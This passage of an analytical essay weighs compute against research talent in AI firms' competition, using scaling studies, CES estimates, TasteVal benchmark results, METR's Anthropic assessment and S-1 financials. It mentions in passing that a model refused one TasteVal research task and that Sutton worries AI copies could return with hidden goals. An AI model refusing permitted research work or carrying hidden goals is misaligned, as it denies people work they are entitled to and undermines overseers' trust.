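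Nine of the 36 improvements needed almost no compute, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its answer, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of these still needed hardware as fast as several hundred H100s, but only for short tests. The compute used to develop the other improvements grew about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute a dollar could buy grew only about 1.3-fold, so researchers spent more money on each one. If the trend continues to 2028, a typical improvement will need about 10²⁴ FLOP.

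The two advances that Gundlach and colleagues found most valuable were the Transformer and a better way of dividing compute between model size and text. By Barnett's figures, all the published experiments on the Transformer took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which a single H100 could perform in little more than a day at 40% utilisation. DeepMind's experiments on dividing compute took about 10²³ FLOP, roughly 2,600 times as much, because studying how models behave at different sizes meant training models of many sizes. A clever team with few chips could therefore have found the Transformer, but it couldn't have done DeepMind's study.

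University researchers produced only seven of the 36 improvements, and six of those seven took less than 10²¹ FLOP. We would expect this if a lack of chips limits what universities can attempt.

Barnett's totals underestimate the compute needed for discovery because they leave out experiments that the researchers never published. If a team tried 20 ideas for each one that worked, and each idea needed similar compute, the real figure would be 20 times as high. Barnett also had to leave out discoveries that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind keep secret, which may well have needed more compute. And the count gives every improvement equal weight, although a few mattered far more than the rest.

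### Substitutes and complements

Economists have a standard formula for how far one input can replace another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research. It is called the CES production function, for "constant elasticity of substitution":

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research a firm does, K is its research compute and L is its research labour. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight compute has. The elasticity σ measures how easily compute and labour can replace each other. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and a firm short of researchers can compensate by running more experiments. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and more of one is of limited use without more of the other. If σ is 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ). If σ is 0, only the scarcer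 input counts.

Suppose two firms have equally good research staff, but one has far more compute. L can count an excellent researcher as several ordinary ones, so this also describes a firm that has bought many chips and hired few good people to use them. With γ at 0.5, the better-supplied firm does this much research for each unit its rival does:

| σ | With 10 times the compute | With 100 times the compute |
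|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.08 | 1.08 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 |

If σ is 0.5, the firm can never do more than twice as much research as its rival, however many chips it buys, because the extra chips sit idle until somebody thinks of a good use for them. If σ is 2.58, a firm with enough chips can do far more research than a rival whose people are equally good, and could beat one whose people are considerably better.

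Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When compute gets cheaper relative to salaries, a firm that wants to do research as cheaply as possible will shift towards compute, and the higher σ is, the larger the shift. Compute did get much cheaper relative to salaries, and the firms used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ was 2.58, which implies that compute and researchers are strong substitutes.

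Whitfill and Wu then replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could afford, because researchers at the frontier may have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the latest ones. If so, a firm whose compute and model size have both doubled can't run twice as many useful experiments. With this change, their estimate of σ was −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative value, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make experiments and researchers almost perfect complements. The price of a near-frontier experiment had risen faster than salaries, but the firms had not shifted their spending from experiments to people.

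The two estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about whether small experiments can show what will happen at large scale, the question raised by the example with methods A and B. If small experiments can show this, firms can do more research every year as compute gets cheaper. If they can't, a useful experiment costs more as frontier models grow, and a firm has to choose its few experiments well.

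Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every firm in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true fraction were different but constant, σ would not change, but it would if the fraction varied over time. The assumption also holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, so the second estimate can't reflect any real change in that number. The first estimate fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute another way, which would make compute and researchers mild complements. The labour figures count employees without adjusting for ability, so they don't measure what an exceptional researcher is worth.

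### Star researchers

In 2025 some firms evidently thought an exceptional researcher was worth tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, judging by the pay packages that David Cahn, an investor at Sequoia Capital, describes in *Why AI Labs Are Starting to Look Like Sports Teams*. Cahn recalls that a year earlier people had talked mostly about the size of computing clusters, and five well-funded groups seemed to be the only contenders left. New companies such as Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and DeepSeek then emerged and presented their people as their main advantage. Cahn concludes that "large-scale clusters alone are insufficient" and that firms need talented people to find the next breakthrough.

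His best example is Meta, which had enough chips but still bought 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alex Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory.

Epoch AI, by contrast, calls compute the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier, and doubts that better methods can make up for having ten times less of it. Both could easily be right, since Cahn claims that a firm with a large cluster can still lose, and Epoch AI that a firm with a small one probably will. Cahn's point matters more among the few firms that already have enormous clusters. He also has an interest in making it, since Sequoia invests in AI start-ups and would have fewer to choose from if only the owners of giant clusters could compete.

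Researchers' salaries make more sense when compared with spending on compute. If OpenAI paid one researcher $100 million a year, that person would cover the cost by making the company's planned $50 billion of compute for 2026 only 0.2% more productive. A firm with a tenth of the compute would need a 2% improvement from the same person. The largest buyers of compute can therefore afford to bid the most for talent, and Epoch AI thinks they probably do have the best people. This helps them only if they hire well, because bad hires would waste more compute at a larger firm.

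### Whether a firm can buy judgement as compute

Until recently, a firm that wanted better research judgement had to hire somebody, but it may now be able to run a model instead. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared the judgement of AI models with that of 24 human experts, many of them recently employed at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford.

TasteVal has eight research tasks, which Jaffe and Sherburn keep secret so that nobody can train a model on them. They published a similar task that they had not used, which asks the researcher to choose 500 million tokens of text from a messy pool of about five billion, in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them will do as well as possible in all nine. The model or human expert attempting a task can only describe experiments. A separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on one H100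 chip and reports the results. Using the same agent for everyone separates judgement from programming skill. Each attempt gets 40 hours of chip time.

At least two experts tried each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn asked how much experimental compute a model needed to match the best expert attempt. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that attempt, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This figure comes from seven tasks because the model refused one. An attempt cost $282 on average for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert.

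The experts' results varied widely, so a typical expert would presumably do even worse against Opus 5.5 than the best one did. But the model was better at reaching a good result quickly than at reaching an outstanding one. After the full 40 hours, its improvement over a deliberately weak starting solution was only 1.14 times the best expert's.

Jaffe and Sherburn also varied how much one model thought. Claude Opus 5.0 was 0.58 times as efficient as the best experts at low effort, 0.97 times at medium effort and 1.29 times at maximum effort. They then made it keep thinking while its experiments ran, and it began to write down predictions of the results and rules for when to stop an experiment early. This increased its efficiency by a further factor of about 1.38 and its cost by 53%, though the confidence interval for the efficiency gain includes no gain.

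So a firm can turn compute into judgement, at least on small problems. In TasteVal, chip time for experiments came to about $100 of the $282, and most of the rest went on running the models. But a single experiment at a frontier developer may occupy thousands of chips, and having a model reason at length about it beforehand would then add very little to the cost.

It is less clear that a firm can do the reverse and replace judgement with more chips. TasteVal measures how quickly a researcher makes progress using one chip. A second chip would allow two experiments at once, but the researcher would have to plan both before seeing either result. A researcher with twice the judgement would make the same progress in half the time on one chip, using each result to plan the next experiment.

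### What the tests leave out

Frontier research is messier than TasteVal, whose tasks have a clear score that usually takes less than ten minutes to calculate. Developers often have to decide what to measure. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks the drop isn't statistically significant, but it is in the expected direction.

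The models' methods also had some weaknesses. The strongest human experts began by measuring how much their results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, another of Anthropic's models, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. This wastes a few hours on one chip, but a firm that mistook a chance result for progress before its largest training run could waste much more.

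Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 final solutions by AI systems and about 1,600 other experiments, and it found none with a component that was new to the literature. The human experts' solutions didn't contain one either. Most people and recent models did well by combining known techniques. A lack of chips doesn't fully explain this, because 40 hours on an H100 at 40% utilisation comes to almost 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, more than all the published experiments on the Transformer used. Both groups were also working on a problem someone else had set, with a score to improve and a deadline, and people rarely invent a new kind of network under those conditions.

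Choosing the problem is a part of research judgement that TasteVal doesn't measure. Other tests suggest that models are worse at this part. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) showed models 92 pairs of proposals for research on AI safety and asked which was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Another human researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time.

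Zhong, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched people fairly well on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Both tests reward a model for agreeing with people, so a model with much better judgement than the research community would sometimes lose marks for disagreeing. A low score is therefore only moderate evidence of poor judgement.

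### Anthropic's speed-up

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, studied what happens when a frontier firm uses such models for its own research. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks to the end of October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

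METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If both numbers are right, Anthropic would have sped up by only about a fifth without AI's help. The main measurement, an index that combines many benchmarks, has its own problems. On Anthropic's version of the index, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, but METR got 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other firms' are.

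Before METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic used its right to remove non-public information and took out most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to the report, Anthropic removed it because it could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic seems to think its competitors could learn something useful from how it does research. That would be odd if Anthropic's research had sped up only because it had more chips, although the missing evidence may also include figures on compute.

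The speed-up may also have started well before the public heard of it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

METR studied only Anthropic, so its findings don't show whether the firm gained on its rivals. OpenAI and Google may have sped up just as much. But the findings make it hard to treat AI systems that do research as a distant possibility when asking what firms can do with compute.

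### When the researchers run on chips

The compute reading has a new argument here, and it may be the best one available. Compute and researchers used to be separate inputs, and a firm with fewer chips could hope to win with better people. Once AI systems can do the research, the firm with more chips can run more researchers. Whitfill and Wu write the total research labour as

L = H + AK′/c

where H is human labour, K′ is the compute a firm uses to run AI researchers, c is the compute that one AI researcher needs at the start, and A is the quality of the firm's algorithms. Better algorithms let a firm run more AI researchers on the same chips.

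Suppose AI researchers become so numerous that H hardly matters. A firm with total research compute C puts a share s into experiments and the rest into AI researchers. Because doubling both inputs in the CES function doubles the output, its research is

F(sC, (1 − s)AC/c) = C × F(s, (1 − s)A/c)

So a firm with twice the compute does twice the research, whatever σ is. In the earlier table, a low σ protected a firm with good people from a rival with 100 times its chips. It no longer does when the rival can use some of those chips to run AI systems that do the work of the researchers it lacks.

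Doubling the amount of research may not double progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work and some questions can't be answered until others have been. Whitfill and Wu allow for this by raising F to a power of at most 1. If the power were 0.5, to pick an illustrative value, OpenAI's methods would have improved only 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast as Anthropic's in 2025, despite OpenAI having 1.4 to 2.4 times as much compute. The formula also still includes A, since a firm whose algorithms are twice as good can run twice as many AI researchers on each chip. Past good judgement therefore still helps.

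A common reply is that experiments will remain a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists experimental compute, human labour, and the compute for training and running models among the things that could hold back AI systems that improve themselves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) likewise warns that experimental compute could be a strong complement to research labour, meaning that extra AI researchers would add little without more compute to test their ideas.

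This is a good reply to anyone who expects AI researchers to bring explosive progress without more chips. It doesn't help the researcher reading of the bitter lesson, because experimental compute is still compute. If σ is 0.5 and every firm has more AI researchers than it can use, each firm does research in proportion to its experimental compute. A low σ favours whoever has the scarcer input, which used to be good researchers but will be chips if good researchers become plentiful.

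A firm may also keep its best research models to itself, which matters much more. Among released models, efficiency on TasteVal has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that trend held for frontier research, a firm that used a model privately for six months before its rivals could get an equally good one would be about four times as efficient with its experimental compute. Given the uncertainty in the trend, the figure could be anywhere from 2.3 to 12, but even 2.3 is almost as large as the highest estimate of OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic. A firm could then lead because it already has the best model, even if a rival owns more chips.

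Epoch AI expects the firms with the most compute to benefit from AI systems that do research, because they can run more copies of the best models. It thinks the gap in capability could widen even if the gap in compute stayed the same. That would follow if the firm with the most chips also had the best model. If one firm had the most chips and another had the best model, the outcome would depend on which advantage was larger.

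The stronger reply for the researcher reading is that people still have to set the direction. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many tasks that can't easily replace each other, some of which only people can do. AI can get cheaper to run, which gives a firm more of what AI already does, or more capable, which shrinks the share of tasks left to people. Suppose people must still do a tenth of the work in a project. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would go only ten times as fast, and another billion dollars of chips wouldn't make it any faster.

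Jaffe and Sherburn put their results into an economic model of AI research. If AI directed all the experiments and no research money went to people, progress in methods could sustain itself under most plausible assumptions. If a third of the money still went to people, progress could not sustain itself once experiments took more than about 30% of research spending, which could easily happen. They assumed, generously, that the trend on their small tasks also holds for frontier research.

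No one knows how long people will keep this role. On TASTE, Fable 5 was already somewhat better than chance at picking the stronger proposal. If models become as good at choosing problems as Opus 5.5 is at designing experiments, firms will be able to get that part of research judgement by buying compute too.

### Sutton on the next 70 years

AI systems that can do research would also change the reasoning behind the bitter lesson. In Chung's version, compute gets cheaper faster than people become better researchers. Patel pointed out to Sutton in 2025 that this would stop being true once AI could do research, because the supply of researchers would then grow as fast as compute. He asked whether it might make sense to go back to building a solution for each problem by hand, with millions of AI systems doing the work.

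Sutton resisted the question at first. If general methods had already produced such an AI, he said, "then we're done". Patel replied that there would still be room for improvement, as there had been between AlphaGo and AlphaZero. He asked again whether adding complexity would still be a mistake with billions of AI researchers to do it. Sutton said, "The bitter lesson, who cares about that?" He called it an empirical observation about one 70-year period, and said it needn't apply to the next 70 years.

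People who expect compute to decide everything once AI does the research therefore can't cite Sutton in support. They may still be right, since their argument that a firm with more chips can run more AI researchers doesn't depend on the bitter lesson. The result could even contradict the lesson. If AI researchers became cheap enough to write expert knowledge into a system for every problem, the firm with the most compute might lead by relying on expert knowledge, the approach that lost in chess and Go.

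Sutton asked what an AI should do with more computing power. It could make itself more capable, or it could send out a copy of itself to learn about something else and report back. He worried that what the copy brought back might contain viruses or hidden goals that would change the original, and he wasn't sure which choice was better. A firm with more chips than its rivals faces a similar choice between training a larger model and running more copies of the one it has, and if it chooses badly, it could lose much of the advantage it paid for.

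## How long each advantage lasts, and how good models pay for compute

Even a firm that uses its chips well may lead its rivals for only months, whereas Sutton's "long run" is a little longer than a research project and his examples took decades. It therefore matters whether a better method or a larger stock of chips keeps its value longer.

A famous method doesn't stay exclusive for long. Epoch AI notes that several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, sometimes using several times less training compute. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks, but OpenAI had probably finished o1 some time before announcing it. An earlier example is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outline of its design built a rival within seven months, though the rival scored about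 80% on a standard test where AlphaFold 2 had scored 90%. The whole field had heard about both methods. A firm could keep a method exclusive for longer by never mentioning it, and outsiders wouldn't know.

Nobody can copy a stock of chips, but its relative value falls quickly. If a firm with ten times its rival's compute stopped buying while the rival kept up the frontier's fivefold annual growth, the rival would catch up in about 17 months. At this rate, OpenAI's compute advantage over Anthropic in 2025, a factor of 1.4 to 2.4, equaled only 2.5 to 6.5 months of growth, about as long as rivals took to copy o1.

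So among the top firms, a lead in chips isn't obviously more durable than a lead in methods. But a firm with enough money can renew a lead in chips by buying more every year, while it can't be sure of making another discovery.

### Catching up with less compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI considered whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by inventing better methods faster than the leaders, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the outputs of the leaders' models.

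Firms behind the leaders could overtake them only by inventing new methods. Epoch AI doubts that these firms will invent faster, because the leaders can run more experiments and pay more for researchers.

Copying takes time, because even a developer that understood a new method on the day a rival released it would have to train a new model. That might take three months, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying evidently hasn't removed their need to find out what works. The leaders can also copy from them, as Meta did with MiniMax's precision fix. Epoch AI cites an economic estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. It admits that this isn't directly comparable, but an effect of that size is unlikely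 to make up for a tenfold gap in compute.

The evidence is better for distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models from Alibaba, the gain was equivalent to using several times more pre-training compute on a test of difficult science questions, and several orders of magnitude more on a mathematics test. Epoch AI is suspicious of such a large difference between two tests and looks for broader evidence. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much text, but distillation was only one part of its training method. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini is probably several times smaller than GPT-5, yet people preferred the larger model in only about 56% of comparisons.

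Distillation doesn't need much data either. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, may have collected 100 billion. But smaller models learn less of the original model's ability. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do worse outside the tests their developers had in mind. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of task probably still has to do its own reinforcement learning. The leaders can also keep their best models private.

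Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap by several times without closing it, and that all three routes together probably don't close it either. It calls its evidence limited and doesn't rule out a breakthrough as large as reasoning models. The judgement seems reasonable, but it is a closer call than it looks. If distillation were worth a factor of three, a developer with a tenth of the compute would need methods about 3.3 times as efficient as the leaders' to make up the rest. At the rate of progress Epoch AI estimates elsewhere, that is a lead of roughly six months, which would be hard but not unrealistic to achieve.

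### When a newcomer makes the discovery

Defenders of the compute reading have a good argument that the incumbents would keep their lead even if a small newcomer found a much better method. A method that beats the leaders with little compute should do even better with a lot, which the newcomer doesn't have. A one-gigawatt data centre campus finished in 2026 costs about $45 billion, including the chips, and takes one to two years to build. The incumbents already have such campuses, so they can work out the method and use it at full scale before the newcomer has built one, much as they all adopted reasoning after o1.

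This is convincing if the method becomes known within a year or so and the incumbents are willing to use it, which Javed doubts. It also assumes that the newcomer has to build its own data centers. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, so a firm with enough money can sometimes avoid the wait by renting, if somebody has chips to spare. Investors might well provide the money after seeing a remarkable small model.

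The argument also gives a reason to expect the next leader to be one of the few firms that already have enormous clusters, but no reason to expect it to be the firm with the largest. If Anthropic makes a discovery and Google and OpenAI copy it, all three have the chips to use it.

### How slowly a gap can close

The model of Fogelson and colleagues, in which one developer's budget grows and another's stays fixed, also shows how a gap changes over time. With the scaling law used earlier, the difference between the two developers' errors after t years is

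k[C₀(hm)^t]^(−a) − k[C₀(bhm)^t]^(−a)

C₀ is the effective compute both developers start with. Each year, compute per dollar grows by a factor h, better methods and data multiply effective compute by m, and the richer developer's budget grows by b. The gap starts at zero, grows, and eventually disappears because both terms shrink towards zero.

The gap between the two developers can grow for a long time. With h = 1.4, m = 10 and b = 3.5, which are close to Epoch AI's estimates, and a = 0.05 as before, it widens for about six years, until it equals 14% of the error both developers started with. It doesn't fall to half that size until almost 17 years after the start. The poorer developer catches up in the long run, but few companies plan that far ahead.

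Fogelson and colleagues point out that their model assumes everyone gets the same methods. A leading firm might keep some of its methods secret, or develop ones that only work with its particular chips and software. Suppose the richer developer's methods improve tenfold a year, but only enough leaks out for the poorer developer's to improve threefold. The gap then peaks after about eight years and is two and a half times as large as it would be if both had the same methods. It still closes eventually, unless shared progress stops altogether.

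Some rewards also go entirely to whoever ranks first. A government might give a contract to the developer with the best score, however small its lead. So a richer developer could keep winning such contracts even as the difference in quality shrank to almost nothing.

The budget growth in the example can't last long. By the time the gap peaks, the richer developer's annual budget has grown more than 2,000-fold. If it started from the $50 billion that OpenAI committed for 2026, it would be spending more than $100 trillion a year, roughly the output of the world economy. The compute reading treats a firm's budget as given, but a firm has to earn or raise that money. Fogelson and colleagues say that compute spending can keep growing exponentially only if revenue grows fast enough to justify it.

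### How Anthropic and OpenAI got the money

Tully reports in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. (An S-1 is the document a company files before it sells shares to the American public.) Anthropic earned about two thirds of what it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025, and about twice what it spent on compute in the second quarter of 2026.

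Most of that compute went into research. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for developing future models and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Revenue from its current models covered both the cost of serving customers and all the compute for developing the next ones, leaving about $4 billion for salaries and everything else.

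Investors provided much more money than customers did. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of $965 billion. *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) summarises the announcement, which reported annualised revenue of more than $47 billion and listed new supply deals. Amazon would provide up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, and Google and Broadcom another 5. OpenAI had estimated that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts in total at the end of 2025.

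Anthropic then sold shares to the public on 19 November. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the offering raised $81 billion at $83 a share and that the company was worth about $1.75 trillion by the end of the day. The banks then used an option to buy extra shares. According to Anthropic (2026), this brought the total to $93.5 billion, of which the company received $91.6 billion before fees. Seven chip and cloud companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price. At $45 billion a gigawatt, the money Anthropic received from both sales would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts of data centres, more than OpenAI had in total in 2025.

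OpenAI had a good spring too, raising $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. Its revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter, and it had expected to finish the year with annualised revenue of at least $70 billion, according to Huxiu's *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026). But annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier. Insiders said customers were disappointed by OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). OpenAI also cut the target for its next funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion, and Huxiu reports that it had raised only about $11 billion by 6 November.

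The popularity of OpenAI's models doesn't explain the changes in its revenue very well. OpenAI released the popular GPT-6 in September, too late to explain most of the third quarter's growth. It released the unpopular GPT-6.2 on 17 November, when revenue had already been flat for about seven weeks. Something else must have held revenue back in October, perhaps competition from Anthropic.

Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when its revenue was $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, partly attributes this to a "rough patch" in how good Anthropic's models were in practice compared with OpenAI's. He also mentions that customers may use less AI in the summer. The first explanation may be right, but Anthropic's revenue still grew by 45%, almost as fast as OpenAI's.

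There is better evidence that revenue depends on new models in general. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's current revenue comes from models that are at most six months old, so a firm can't rely on an old model for revenue for long. The figure doesn't show how long a lead over rivals lasts, since customers may switch to a firm's newest model even if the old one hadn't fallen behind.

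Customers also don't necessarily pay for the most capable model. On the day OpenAI released GPT-6.2, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the model very intelligent but admitted that the company had a lot to do to make it easier to work with, Huxiu reports. Sales matter too. About 80% of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, whereas OpenAI has more than 100 million paying ChatGPT users and a growing advertising business.

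### A short lead and a long contract

A firm can turn a brief lead in models into a longer-lasting supply of compute. Many of Anthropic's customers can leave with little or no notice, but its contracts for compute are much harder to end, so it will keep the chips even if a rival releases a better model next spring. Tully counts $630 billion in compute contracts, 70% of which Anthropic can't cancel. Kahn gets $475 billion for cloud computing alone and up to $750 billion with leased chips, while Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion.

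Anthropic will also still have to pay for the compute it has committed to buy. Williams (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars for these commitments to pay off. At the end of June, Anthropic held more cash than any company outside banking except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, but far less than it had committed to spend. Amodei had warned about this kind of bankruptcy risk in February.

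OpenAI has promised to spend $750 billion on computing infrastructure by 2030, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026). The two firms' commitments now look similar, although OpenAI had considerably more compute in 2025. The totals aren't strictly comparable, because the contracts cover different periods and different things.

### Which came first

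This makes cause and effect hard to separate. Imagine two firms that each have 100 units of compute. One discovers a better method, and its rival takes a year to copy it. During that year, the first firm's better model attracts customers and investors, and it uses their money to expand to 200 units while its rival reaches 130. Anyone who compares the firms after the rival has copied the method will see that the one with more compute has the better model, and could easily conclude that compute put it ahead. Compute keeps it ahead now, but it took the lead by discovering the method, which also brought in the money for the extra compute.

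Anthropic's history fits this example fairly well. It had less compute than OpenAI in 2025, its revenue took off in early 2026, and most of its enormous contracts and funding came during or after that. But it was already spending billions of dollars a year on compute, and it had raised this money before it had much revenue, from investors betting on future models. So Anthropic's rise is evidence that the largest buyer of compute doesn't have to lead, but it doesn't show that a firm can lead without billions of dollars' worth of chips.

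Firms with older businesses offer a cleaner test. Google and Meta can pay for data centres with advertising revenue, and a disappointing model doesn't immediately cut off that money. Google's parent, Alphabet, raised its planned capital spending for 2025 from $75 billion to $85 billion after strong earnings, most of which didn't depend on who had the best language model. If such a firm gets far more compute for reasons unrelated to its models and then takes the lead, the compute is more likely to be the cause. The test is still imperfect, because Google also builds data centres to rent to successful AI firms, including Anthropic.

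xAI, which SpaceX now owns, built Colossus 1 with the help of Musk's wealth and reputation, well before it had many customers. Anthropic now uses the whole cluster under a contract with SpaceX that runs until May 2029. xAI was the fastest builder, but Anthropic could earn more from the chips.

It is therefore partly true that compute goes to whoever pays most. But if a firm can pay most because it already has a good model, its spending is partly a result of its lead, so it can't fully explain that lead. Sellers of compute also choose whom to support. Google competes with Anthropic, supplies it with chips and owns some of its shares, and part of the money Google invests in Anthropic will come back as payment for computing.

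### What money can't buy quickly

Epoch AI thinks the gap in compute between American and Chinese firms is unlikely to narrow much before 2028 or 2029, because of export controls and because China will struggle to make enough chips. It is much less sure about the longer run. Chinese firms can still smuggle chips or rent them through the cloud. Fogelson and colleagues conclude that export controls can preserve a gap indefinitely on measures that have no maximum, but only delay a firm on measures that do.

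American firms mostly have to wait for buildings and electricity. Amazon's promise of up to 5 gigawatts is for future capacity, and Anthropic can't build a new campus by the end of the year with the money from its November share sale. Unless a firm can rent spare chips, the compute it can use today depends on what it could commit to a year or two ago. A firm whose model is the best for six months may therefore lose its lead before the compute it bought with that success is running.

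## Whether the firms with most compute have led

That delay also makes it hard to tell from any one model how much a firm's compute helped. Comparing hundreds of models averages out some of this noise. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025 to find out how much of the difference in performance came from compute and how much from "secret sauce", meaning methods that one developer has and others lack.

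The study measured performance by MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, and corrected the scores for guessing. It left out reasoning models because it had no figures for the compute they use to produce an answer.

### Compute, shared progress and secret sauce

Mertens and colleagues fitted this formula:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = β₀ + β log₁₀C + T + D + ε

Here y is a model's score as a fraction and C is its training compute. T depends on when the developer released the model, D depends on which developer released it, and ε is the remainder specific to the individual model. The left side is the log-odds of the score, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. For a model that scores 70%, the ratio is 7/3 and the log-odds are about 0.85. Log-odds suit a test with a maximum score because equal steps in log-odds become smaller steps in the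 score as it approaches 100%.

Mertens and colleagues estimated that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, a figure they call β. Dividing any other effect by β gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would have had the same effect. For example, after allowing for compute and developer, models released from July 2024 onwards scored 0.69 higher in log-odds than models from before October 2023. The same gain from compute alone would have required about 7.5 times as much compute (10^(0.69/0.79)). The researchers attribute this gain to progress that all developers shared.

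Developers differed by more than that in how efficiently they used compute. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft and Nvidia got about 60 times as much. Models from the same firm differed almost as widely. After allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th.

Efficient methods mattered most for small models. Among the major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold over the period, or nearly 8,000-fold with smaller developers included. Some of this efficiency came from distillation, in which a small model is trained on a larger model's outputs, and the formula doesn't count the compute used to train the larger model.

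At the frontier, compute mattered most. The best model of the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the best of the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Compute grew about 5,000-fold between the two, by the study's figures. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama 2's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. The score rose by 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, but these gains were partly offset by a loss of 1.3 because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 was by Meta's.

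They conclude that no firm or country is likely to keep a lead without superior access to compute, which makes their study the best statistical evidence for the compute reading.

### What a compute gap is worth

The formula also gives the gain from having more compute than a rival. Suppose the rival's model scores 70% and the two firms' methods are equally good. The second column below uses the slope for all 809 models. The third uses a slope of 0.47, which Mertens and colleagues found for the 61 larger models from major developers.

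| Compute relative to the rival's | Score with slope 0.79 | Score with slope 0.47 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 73% | 72% |
| 2 times | 75% | 73% |
| 2.8 times | 77% | 74% |
| 10 times | 84% | 79% |
| 100 times | 92% | 86% |

The third column is probably the better guide to the leading firms, because its figures come from models more like theirs. It suggests that doubling compute adds about three points. A customer might not notice a gain that small, but ten times the compute would make a clear difference.

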